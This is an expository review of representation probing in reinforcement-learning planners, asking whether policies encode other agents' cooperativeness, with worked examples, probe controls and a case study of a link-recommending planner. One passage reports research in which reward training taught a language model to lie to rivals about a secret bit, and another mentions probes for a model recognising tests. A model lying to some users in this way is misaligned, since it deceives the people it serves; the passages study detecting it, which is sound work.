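# Do learned policies encode how cooperative other agents are? Representation probing in reinforcement-learning planners

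## Background: planners, hidden traits and probes

Representation probing is a way to find out what information a trained neural network's internal activity contains. A researcher records the numbers inside the network as it processes its input, then fits a small separate model, the probe, to predict some property from them. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers and language models, and now also apply it to networks that have learned by trial and error to deal with other agents, human or artificial. In these networks, the probe can predict a property of the other agents that the network never received as input, such as the cards they hold, how skilled they are or how readily they cooperate.

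### Reinforcement learning, planners and social dilemmas

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation at each step, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's network so that it collects more reward over time. The result is a policy, which maps what the agent observes to the probabilities of its possible actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the goal as choosing the policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards.

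A planner is a learned agent that acts on a group of other agents to improve the group's outcome. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. One set the tax brackets in a simulated economy to maximise the product of productivity and equality. Another gave rewards and penalties to the two players of a repeated game. It rewarded cooperation at first, then switched to penalising defection once cooperation had spread and the total rewards had grown large. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner trained to recommend which members of a human group should have links to each other.

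Their game also supplies a small example of a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. Cooperating costs a player 0.05 for each linked neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.10. For two linked players, A and B, one round pays as follows (A's payoff first):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 0.05, 0.05 | −0.05, 0.10 |
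| A defects | 0.10, −0.05 | 0, 0 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does 0.05 better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both get nothing. In the usual notation, T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect (0.10), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (0.05), P is the punishment for mutual defection (0), and S is the payoff of a lone cooperator (−0.05). Most definitions also require that 2R > S + T, so that steady cooperation yields more than taking turns exploiting each other.

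### Why a policy might estimate a trait

Suppose a player who always cooperates can keep or drop a link to a neighbour who cooperates in each round with probability z. The link subtracts 0.05 from the player's payoff and adds 0.10 × z on average, so it is worth keeping only if z is above one half. The neighbour's cooperativeness, z, is a lasting tendency rather than the choice made in any one round. It is a hidden trait, meaning that the player's input does not include it and the player has to infer it from the neighbour's behaviour.

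Suppose half the neighbours have z = 0.8 and half have z = 0.2. After a single defection, the odds are four to one that the neighbour is the uncooperative kind, and the player should drop the link. If the neighbour cooperated for three rounds before defecting, the odds are sixteen to one that it is the cooperative kind, the chance that it cooperates in the next round is about 0.76, and the player should keep the link. The right decision therefore depends on the neighbour's earlier choices as well as its latest one.

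A planner that only added up both players' payoffs would never cut a link, because each cooperative act across the link adds 0.05 net and each defection adds nothing. But links also change later behaviour, so traits matter to a planner. A defector who would start cooperating among cooperators is worth connecting to them, while one who would lead them to defect is not.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) formalise the general problem in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. At the start of each episode (one complete run of the game), the partner's hidden trait z is drawn from a distribution p(z). At step t the policy receives only an observation oₜ, which it may use to update a memory hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), and it picks its action from the probabilities π(aₜ | hₜ). Training maximises the expected sum of rewards γᵗrₜ, where γ discounts later rewards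 and the expectation is over both partners and events within the episode. The input does not include z, and no part of the training objective rewards guessing it. Estimating z helps only if the best action depends on it, in which case a policy whose memory tells partners apart can get more reward than one that treats them all alike.

According to *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019), an optimal agent facing an unknown task can choose its actions using only the current state and the probability of each possible task given everything observed so far. From the learner's side, a partner with a fixed way of behaving is part of the task, so the ideal memory would need to hold only the probabilities of the different values of z.

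### Estimates that designers build in

One way to get such an estimate is to program it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, did this for games in which cooperation is a matter of degree and shows only over many moves. They trained one cooperative policy and one defecting policy by varying the weight that the training reward gave to each player's own gains. They then mixed the two, giving the cooperative policy weight w and the defecting one weight 1 − w, and defined the mixture's cooperation degree as w. The scale gives only an order, so an opponent at 0.6 is more cooperative than one at 0.3 but not necessarily twice as cooperative.

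Wang and colleagues' detector is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network with a memory, that takes in a sequence of game images and outputs the probability that the opponent is cooperative. They trained it only on the two extremes, labelled 1 for cooperative and 0 for uncooperative, then tested it on opponents at steps of 0.1 in between. Its output rose almost linearly with the opponent's true degree of cooperation. In one of the games, players gather apples and can fire a beam that removes a rival for a while. Wang and colleagues name how often an opponent fires as the main indicator of how cooperative it is. The playing agent sets its own cooperation slightly above the detected level. Detection got worse when opponents switched policy often, because the detector takes several episodes to respond to a change.

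An agent may also be unable to see its partner's actions. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) have the agent judge its partner by the rewards the agent itself has received. They first use simulation to estimate the average reward a cooperating agent gets when its partner cooperates, ρ(CC), and when its partner defects, ρ(CD). They then set a threshold between the two, (1 − α)ρ(CC) + αρ(CD), where a higher α makes the agent more lenient. The agent cooperates while its average reward so far is above the threshold and defects when it falls below. This worked in a fishing game where neither player could see the other's side of the lake. It worked less well in a version of Pong where scoring a selfish point occasionally caused the other player a large loss, instead of always causing a small one. The harm took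 a long time to show in the agent's rewards, so defectors could exploit the agent in short games.

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, proposes graded versions of both ideas, but without experiments. Let β, between 0 and 1, be the partner's cooperativeness. The agent can estimate β from actions by starting with a probability for each value of β, multiplying each by the chance that a partner with that β would have taken the observed action, and rescaling the results so they sum to one. It can also estimate β from rewards by looking for the value at which its expected reward equals its observed average reward.

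Counting cooperative acts or averaging rewards does not capture why the other player acted. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) built an agent that infers whether another player is selfish, altruistic or a reciprocator like itself. In one of their games, a donor may pay 1 to give the other player 3. If Alice opens by keeping her money, Bob's agent concludes that she is probably selfish. If she keeps it after Bob has kept his, she may only be retaliating, so the agent remains unsure whether she is selfish or a reciprocator.

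In all these systems, a designer chose the trait and its scale, and knows where the program stores the estimate. Anyone can therefore read the agent's estimate of its partner by printing that value.

### Estimates that arise from reward alone

A network trained only on reward has no such labelled place for an estimate, and may not hold one at all. There is good reason to think that it can learn one. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks with memory on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks, each with a hidden parameter that changed from episode to episode. In the simplest gambling task, the player chooses between two slot machines with unknown odds, and an ideal player has to remember only how often each machine has paid and failed to pay. The trained networks did almost exactly as well as the ideal player.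 A fitted mapping could also translate the ideal player's memory into the network's memory, and back, with little error. This second finding is weaker evidence, because untrained networks often did about as well on the same measure. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that even a random network with memory retains traces of its past inputs. None of the tasks included other agents.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) provides evidence against this. It trained agents to steer small machines whose hidden state the experimenter knows at every step. In one task, the agent and chance jointly produce a string of 0s and 1s, and the agent earns a reward if the number of 1s is even. To do well, it has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. A network with memory tracked this state perfectly when trained on it directly, so it was capable of representing the state. When the same kind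 of network was trained with reward alone and a weak learning algorithm, it did no better than random play, and a probe predicted the state only one percentage point better than always guessing the more common one. With a stronger algorithm, the probe did 13 to 20 points better than that guess, out of a possible 46 or so. Agents rarely earned high reward without a decodable state; mostly, low reward and an undecodable state occurred together. A policy's game score therefore cannot establish whether it encodes a trait, which has to be measured in the policy itself.

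### Activations and the linear probe

For any given input, each unit in a network takes on a number, called its activation. The activations from one layer, or from the memory, form a vector h. In a memoryless network, h depends only on the current observation, so it cannot contain anything about a partner that the observation lacks. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one time step to the next, so its h can summarize the whole history. In the case of the neighbour who cooperated three times and then defected, a memoryless network that receives only the latest round has only the defection to go on, while a recurrent network could encode the sixteen-to-one odds.

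The linear probe in its usual form goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). It predicts a property y from the activations by

ŷ = Wh + b,

where W is a table of weights and b a constant. If y is a category, a further function (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. Fitting the probe changes W and b only. The network stays frozen, which means that no error signal flows back from the probe into it.

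A researcher runs the finished policy through many episodes and records h along with the true trait, which is either set by the experimenter or taken from the game's records. The researcher then fits the probe on some episodes and scores it on the rest, the held-out data. Each episode should fall entirely in one set or the other, because moments from the same game are too similar to count as separate evidence. Most researchers keep the probe linear because, as Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) explain in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, the aim is to analyse what the network already does, and a powerful probe could compute the trait by itself.

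Three scores are common for probes. Accuracy is the share of held-out cases that the probe classifies correctly. It is meaningful only when compared with chance, which is usually the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. If 70% of players are cooperators, a probe that is right 70% of the time may have found no information about cooperation. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. R-squared, used for numerical traits, is the share of the variation that the predictions explain. It is 0 for a probe that does no better than always predicting the average, and negative for one that does worse.

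Published probe scores are often modest. *IRumAI* (2026) studied a policy that plays rummy and found that a linear probe on 256 activations predicted which cards the opponent held with an AUC of 0.744. Plain card counting came within 3.4 percentage points of that. *SkyNet* (2026) studied another game with hidden cards, and its best agent gave an R-squared of 0.168 for the total of the opponent's hidden cards. That agent had extra training outputs to encourage it to encode such information, and the version without them scored below zero.

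### Three questions for every case

Three questions help determine what a good probe score means. The first is whether the trait is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it on held-out data better than a stated baseline. The second is whether the network computed the trait or only passed it on from its input. The third is whether the network uses the trait.

The scores above measure decodability. To find out whether the network did any computing, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw input instead of the activations. Sobotka and colleagues did so with language models that played repeated games against an opponent with a hidden strategy. The probe on the raw game record scored close to the probe on the activations for the opponent's mix of actions, which is almost a simple frequency, but it stayed near chance for the opponent's type, a more complicated function of the record.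 Cooperativeness is often closer to the simpler case. In the example with two kinds of neighbour, the log odds are a fixed multiple of the number of cooperative rounds minus the number of defections, so a linear probe could compute them directly from a list of past choices.

It is harder to show that a network uses the information a probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the probe and the network are trained separately, so a probe can succeed on information that plays no part in the network's output. Researchers can test for use by changing the activations and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their probes decoded where the agent was going to push each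 box, and did so far better from the activations than from the board itself. By altering those activations, the researchers could steer the agent into a different plan. Sokoban has no other agents. For a planner, the matching test would alter the encoded cooperativeness of one player, leave the input unchanged, and check whether the planner's recommendations about that player's links change.

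## What a probe's accuracy shows, and the tests it needs

A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with what a network learned about other agents. The current input may already show how cooperative an agent is, nearly all the agents may be equally cooperative, or the probe may have memorised individual agents. Most of the tests for these problems come from research on language models. A small example with known answers helps to show which explanations the tests must distinguish.

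### An example with known limits

Suppose half the players in a game are "high" players, who cooperate 90% of the time, and half are "low" players, who cooperate 40% of the time, with every round independent. A recurrent network receives only a player's latest choice at each step, and a probe predicts the player's type from the network's hidden state.

If the network only passes on the last choice, the probe's best rule is to answer "high" after cooperation and "low" after defection. This rule correctly classifies 90% of the high players and 60% of the low ones, or 75% overall, although the network has kept no information about earlier choices.

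An ideal observer of five rounds does better. Each cooperation multiplies the odds that the player is high by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and each defection divides them by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Four cooperations and one defection make the odds about 4.3 to one in favour of "high", while three and two make them about 3.2 to one against. The observer should therefore answer "high" after four or more cooperations. The chances of being right are:

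- for a high player, 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.919
- for a low player, 1 − (5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵) ≈ 0.913

The average is about 92%. The same calculation for shorter memories gives:

| Rounds remembered | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% |
| 2 | 82.5% |
| 3 | 83.3% |
| 4 | 88.4% |
| 5 | 91.6% |

Only accuracy above 75% is evidence that the network tracks players over time. Accuracy well above 92% after five rounds would be a warning that the probe is using some clue besides the player's five choices, which do not contain enough information to identify the player's type that accurately.

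The 75% input baseline is specific to this input. If the network received a list of all five choices at once, a linear probe on that list could reach 92% by counting the cooperations, without any computation by the network.

### Guessing and untrained networks

The mix of players matters too. If 80% of them are high, following the last choice scores 84%, only four points better than always guessing "high". *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. A probe for named entities (people, places and so on) was 93.5% accurate, but always guessing the most common label scores 86.1%, because most words are not names. A probe for the beginnings of phrases was less accurate, at 85.1%, but it beat guessing the most common label by much more, since that scores only 59.3%.

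Even if a probe beats both guessing and the input baseline, its accuracy may not come from training. An untrained network with memory may also retain traces of its past inputs, as Mikulik and colleagues suspected. Running the same probe on untrained copies of the network tests for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The paper compares a trained network's probe score with the scores from 100 randomly reinitialised copies. If k copies do at least as well, the p-value is (k + 1)/101. On film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether the review was positive far better than guessing did, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech (noun,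 verb and so on), only probes on the middle layers did. The other layers also contained the information, but much of it was already in the input word vectors and survived a pass through random layers.

Comparing against shuffled labels takes less work, but the test can be too easy to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physical equations, found that every smoothly varying quantity passed such a test, because shuffling the values across points destroys the smoothness. A player's trait has the same problem, since it stays constant through a game. If the labels are shuffled round by round, they change abruptly between rounds, and almost any slowly changing activation will fit the real trait better. A fair shuffle reassigns labels between players, keeping each player's label constant through a game.

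### Memorising individual agents

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's score comes from its ability to memorise. They trained probes to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech classes from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random class that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its class. They define selectivity as the score on the real task minus the score on the control task.

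| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the second could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising. Selectivity also distinguished two networks on which probe accuracy was nearly the same. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the ELMo layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied more on word identity.

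In a game, the control task would give each player a random label that stays the same across rounds and episodes. Memorisation is a serious risk when there are few players. Suppose a researcher tests a policy with ten trained partners, five cooperative and five not, each with its own way of moving around. The probe only has to tell the ten partners apart and memorise which ones are cooperative. Splitting the data by episode does not prevent this, because the same ten partners appear in both the training and test sets.

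Splitting the data by agent prevents the probe from memorizing each partner's label, because it then has to classify partners it never met in training. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, took the equivalent precaution with language by keeping words that signal a property in one part of the data from recurring in another. With such a split, the probe can't predict labels assigned to agents at random, so its control score falls to chance. The drawback is that ten partners count as only ten independent cases, however many thousands of rounds they play, so a test on two held-out partners provides very little evidence.

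Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probe that works through a language model's prompt. It scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other tests suggested otherwise. It attributes the discrepancy to the assumption, made when using control tasks, that the network's activations contain nothing that helps predict the random labels. That assumption may not hold. A policy that had learned to recognise individual partners would likewise raise the probe's control score.

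### Properties that come with the trait

Even a probe that generalises to new agents may only pick up something correlated with cooperativeness. For example, cooperative players may be richer, have more links or have more cooperative neighbours.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave the language model Qwen3-14B questions that each called for one of three kinds of reasoning. A linear probe on the model's activations identified the kind with 100% accuracy. They then subtracted from the activations everything that a linear model could predict from each question's source, number of answer options and response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that the format of the questions explains the whole result.

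That conclusion is too strong. Each kind of reasoning came from a single question set, so subtracting the source also subtracts any average difference between the kinds of reasoning. Accuracy had to fall to chance whether the network encoded the source or the kind of reasoning. The experiment does show that the original 100% accuracy could have come from either, and no later correction of the same data can determine which. Researchers need data in which source and kind of reasoning vary separately. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote prompts for this purpose, and suggests that probes meant to detect whether a language model recognises a test may respond mainly to the prompt's layout.

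If a trait overlaps only partly with the features that accompany it, a researcher can shuffle the trait labels within groups of cases that share those features. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a language model's hidden states would work when transplanted. States from early in the model's reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. In a game, the control would shuffle cooperativeness labels among players with the same latest choice and the same number of links. The probe's margin over that control would show how much it detects beyond those two facts.

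### Can activations hold more than the input?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) treat probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They argue that how much information the activations hold is the wrong question. In the example with high and low players, there is one bit of uncertainty about a player's type. Knowing the last choice removes about 0.21 bits, and knowing five rounds removes about 0.67.

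A policy computes its hidden state hₜ from its observations o₁, …, oₜ, and computation cannot add information about the trait z. Therefore

I(z; hₜ) ≤ I(z; o₁, …, oₜ).

Pimentel and colleagues argue that a language model's activations contain the same information as the sentence that produced them. Two different sentences practically never produce the same activations, so someone could in principle recover the sentence from the activations. A perfect probe would then find exactly what the sentence already contained, and we would learn about the language but nothing about the network.

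They conclude that researchers should use the most powerful probe they can, because a weak one underestimates how much information the network contains, and that they should stop penalising memorisation. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. On this view, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is wrong to treat high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes a property.

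In place of selectivity, Pimentel and colleagues measure the gain,

I(z; h) − I(z; c(h)),

where c reduces the activations to something simpler. They compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence. BERT supplied more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and at most 12% more about grammatical relations. In the players' example, c(h) would keep only the last choice, and a network that remembered all five rounds would have a gain of about 0.46 bits.

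The usual reply is that ease of extraction matters more than the amount of information. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but is useless without the key. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a legitimate reading of earlier work, and say that the field needs a proper definition of ease. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) defines it by the number of bits needed to send the labels, and the probe itself, to someone who already has the activations. A property that is hard to extract needs a larger probe or more examples, which makes the message longer. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits the amount of data available to the probe, while *Pareto Probing* (2020) weighs a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

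The reply is convincing for policies because many of them compute action scores as a linear function of the last layer. If the trait is linearly decodable there, the policy can use it without further computation. A linear probe could barely find Sobotka and colleagues' opponent types in the raw game record, so if a probe can easily find such types in a network's hidden state, the network has done some computing. Cooperativeness is a harder case because a linear probe can often read it just as easily from a complete list of past choices. For a trait like this, a probe can most clearly show memory, meaning that the hidden state contains evidence that the current input lacks.

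### When the policy's own actions reveal the trait

Researchers developed these tests mostly on fixed texts, but a policy's actions change its later inputs. Suppose a planner removes one of a player's links after each defection and never restores any. After five rounds, the number of missing links equals the number of defections, so a snapshot of the links is enough to identify the player's type with 92% accuracy. Even a planner with no memory could pass this information from its input to the probe. The input baseline therefore has to include everything in the current input, links as well as choices, and its accuracy here would be 92%.

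A probe can also predict cooperativeness from the action that a policy is about to take. For example, if a planner is about to disconnect the players who have defected most, a probe on its last layer can use that decision to predict who is cooperative. One check is to train the same probe on the policy's action probabilities. If the probe is no more accurate on the activations, it may have found only the decision, and its accuracy is not evidence that the policy encodes a separate estimate of cooperativeness.

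*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a probe's accuracy can mislead. In the paper's game, the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Reward training taught Gemma-2-9B to tell allies the truth and lie to rivals, and it lied in every test with a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe to predict the true bit, using only conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUC was 0.006, meaning it ranked them almost perfectly backwards.

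With allies, the true bit and the correct answer are always the same, so the training data could not determine which of them the probe would follow. The result therefore does not establish that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached an AUC of 1.000 with rivals, but it also had about twice as many examples, which may account for some of the gain. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may also have found only a copy of the input. For a planner, the equivalent fix is to include episodes where the action does not match the trait, such as those where the planner disconnects cooperative players or connects uncooperative ones.

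Information about a model's next output can also be mistaken for a lasting judgement. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied language models that mention several candidate answers while reasoning. Replacing the hidden state from just before one candidate was mentioned with the state from just before another often changed which candidate came next. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention. A probe on a policy may likewise predict the policy's next action without detecting any lasting estimate of the other agent.

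Finally, a planner's actions can affect the label. Someone who returns favours will cooperate more with a planner that treats them well. If the researcher measures cooperativeness by how often each player cooperated during the game, the label partly reflects the planner's actions, and a probe can score well by decoding those actions. Fixing cooperativeness in advance with scripted players, or measuring it in a separate game, is safer.

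Another safeguard is to record games in which actions are random, so that the actions carry no information about the trait, and feed the same recordings to the trained and untrained networks. The drawback is that the recordings may include situations that the trained policy would never have brought about, and its activations there may be unusual.

### Present but unused

None of these tests shows that a network uses what a probe finds. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. They then probed the networks for tense on new sentences, half in the past and half in the present, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The probe was 82.8% accurate on one typical network, and 82.9% accurate on the same type of network trained on an equal amount of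 ordinary data.

Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the two scores were 63.1% and 63.8%. Policies usually start from random weights, so these lower figures are probably the better guide to them. In a separate test with artificial strings, the researchers inserted an irrelevant letter at random into half the strings, and a probe detected its presence well above chance. Smaller networks retained less information about the letter.

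The matching experiment for a game would train a second policy among players who are all equally cooperative, then probe it among players who differ in cooperativeness. If probing were equally accurate for both policies, the usefulness of tracking cooperativeness during training could not explain that accuracy.

Elazar and colleagues tested directly whether BERT uses a property, by removing the property and measuring how much BERT's word predictions worsened. They fitted a linear probe to BERT's activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated both steps on what remained until no linear probe did appreciably better than guessing. They then passed the altered activations to the layer that predicts words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

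| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginnings of phrases | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could detect where phrases begin, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information lowered it by 32 points, far more than the random control did. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing them meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random did nearly as much damage. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much the removal lowered BERT's accuracy.

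Whether a network uses a property can also depend on the situation. These figures come from sentences in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 0.3.

### How far to trust an intervention

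A good intervention changes all of the network's information about the trait and nothing else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls these two requirements completeness and selectivity (not in Hewitt and Liang's sense), and scores an intervention by their harmonic mean. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has no completeness, so it scores zero.

If behaviour does not change, the network may still use the trait. The simplest reason is redundancy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, in which a network copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off A does not change the output, because B alone is enough, even though the network uses both. A planner could be redundant in the same way if it can judge a player both from its own memory and from the player's current links.

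The probe may also point in the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied a small network that predicts symbols from a source with three hidden states. An ideal predictor has to keep track of the probability of each state, much as an ideal player keeps track of a partner's probable type. They compared an ordinary least-squares probe with a ridge probe, which penalises large weights:

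| Probe | Error in decoding the probabilities | Error after steering along the probe's directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge | 0.00399 | 0.002 |

The ordinary probe decoded the probabilities about 40 times more precisely, but changing the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the network's predictions. The ridge probe was less precise but steered the predictions mostly as intended. The cause lies in how the fitting sets the weight on each direction of activity (more exactly, on each principal component):

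weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, a direction along which the activations hardly vary gets an enormous weight if it has even a trace of correlation with the target. In this network, one such direction carried 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. Testing on held-out data did not expose the problem. Emneby and colleagues chose λ by trying out interventions, and their theory covers probes for numerical quantities, whereas most probes are classifiers. Still, a failed attempt to steer with an unpenalised probe is poor evidence that a policy ignores a trait.

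Probes can also miss information that matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, altering the parts of the network that represent the objects changed the answer, although probes found little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from those parts, but altering them no longer affected the answer.

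Before interpreting a null result, researchers should check that their intervention can change behaviour at all. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* first tried to steer a model's answer at the point where the model gives it, but succeeded in none of 400 cases. The paper therefore draws no conclusion from that method.

A successful intervention can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common methods push activations into states that never occur naturally. This is sometimes harmless, but it can trigger computations that the network does not normally perform. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured this risk by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so the models' answers did not change. Liu and Chen then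 trained interventions to change which pronoun a model chose. For the kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through the added pathways.

Liu and Chen had built pathways into those models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes showed signs of a similar problem. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes did in one grammar test, where Liu and Chen had barred the intervention from using the directions that normally carry the information. Their detection method was unreliable when every unit stayed within its usual range, so the true rates could be higher.

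One way to reduce the risk in a planner is to replace the hidden state for a cooperative player with a naturally occurring one, recorded for an uncooperative player in a similar position. Swaps between players of the same type would show how much of the change comes from the swapping itself.

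## A planner that rewires human groups: the game, the training and the results

McKee and colleagues trained a planner on simulated players, then had it recommend links to groups of people playing for real money. Cooperation rose in those groups but fell in groups with no planner or a simpler one. The planner's network has no memory, which limits what its activations can contain about any player.

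### The game

Sixteen players are linked in a network. In each of 15 rounds, every player chooses to cooperate or defect, and the choice applies to all of that player's neighbours. With the costs and benefits given earlier, a player with six neighbours, four of whom cooperate, earns 0.10 by cooperating and 0.40 by defecting.

After each round, the planner receives the current links and every player's latest choice. It can recommend adding a link between two players or removing an existing one. The players accept or refuse, and the links change accordingly before the next round. The rules put no other limit on the network, so a group can become fully connected, or some players can end up with no neighbours.

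McKee and colleagues recruited participants online and admitted only those who answered three questions about the rules correctly, which 74.2% did. Each person played in only one group. Participants did not know how many rounds there would be, so they could not plan to defect in the last one. The researchers removed anyone who stopped responding, and groups finished with 14.6 players on average. Participants earned an average of $11.79 for about 26 minutes.

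### From links and choices to recommendations

The planner is a graph neural network, which computes over nodes and the links between them. Its design comes from *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018). The input is a vector v for each node (here, a player), a vector e for each link, and a vector u of features of the whole group. Since the planner also has to recommend new links, its network presumably has a vector for every pair of players, marked as linked or not.

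One message-passing step updates all of these vectors in order:

1. For each pair, a small neural network combines the pair's vector with those of its two players and the global vector: e′ = φᵉ(e, vᵢ, vⱼ, u).
2. For each player, the updated vectors of that player's pairs are summed, and a second small network combines the sum with the player's own vector: v′ = φᵛ(Σe′, v, u).
3. A third small network updates the global vector from the sums over all pairs and all players: u′ = φᵘ(Σe′, Σv′, u).

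McKee and colleagues' planner does this twice. Suppose player A defected in the last round and has five neighbours, all of whom cooperated. The first step can summarise these facts in A's vector. The second step can then use that summary and player B's to update the vector for the pair A–B. A recommendation about their link can therefore depend on both players' neighbourhoods and their own latest choices.

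The same three small networks handle every player and every pair. As Battaglia and colleagues point out, this lets one graph network work on groups of any size. It also means no part of the planner is reserved for a particular player, so two players with the same latest choice and equivalent positions in the graph get identical vectors unless the input includes names.

The planner also retains no information between rounds. A player who has cooperated ten times in a row produces the same activations as one who has just cooperated for the first time, unless their links or neighbours differ. Their links often will differ, because earlier choices affected the planner's recommendations, which in turn shaped the links. The current network is therefore an indirect and incomplete record of past behaviour.

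The final vectors for the pairs determine the probabilities of the possible recommendations, which is the policy. The final global vector gives a value estimate V, a prediction of future reward. Training used a method called advantage actor-critic, which compares what happened with what the value estimate predicted. In its simplest form, the advantage of an action is

r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward, s is the state of the game before the action and s′ the state after it. A positive advantage makes the recommendations that the planner has just given more likely in similar situations, and a negative one makes them less likely. The reward combined the players' accumulated capital with a measure of the quality of the recommendations.

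### The simulated players

Learning by trial and error takes far more games than people can play, so McKee and colleagues trained each copy of the planner in simulation, for up to 50 million rounds. Their experiments with people totaled 87 groups and about 1,300 rounds.

Each simulated player has a disposition θ, drawn from a normal distribution when the player is created and fixed from then on. After the first round, the player cooperates with probability

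P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁xₛ + β₂xₙ + β₃xᵣ + θ))),

where xₛ is the number of neighbours, xₙ is the number who cooperate and xᵣ is the share who cooperate. All simulated players have the same β values. In the first round, when there is no behaviour to react to, the probability depends only on θ and two shared constants.

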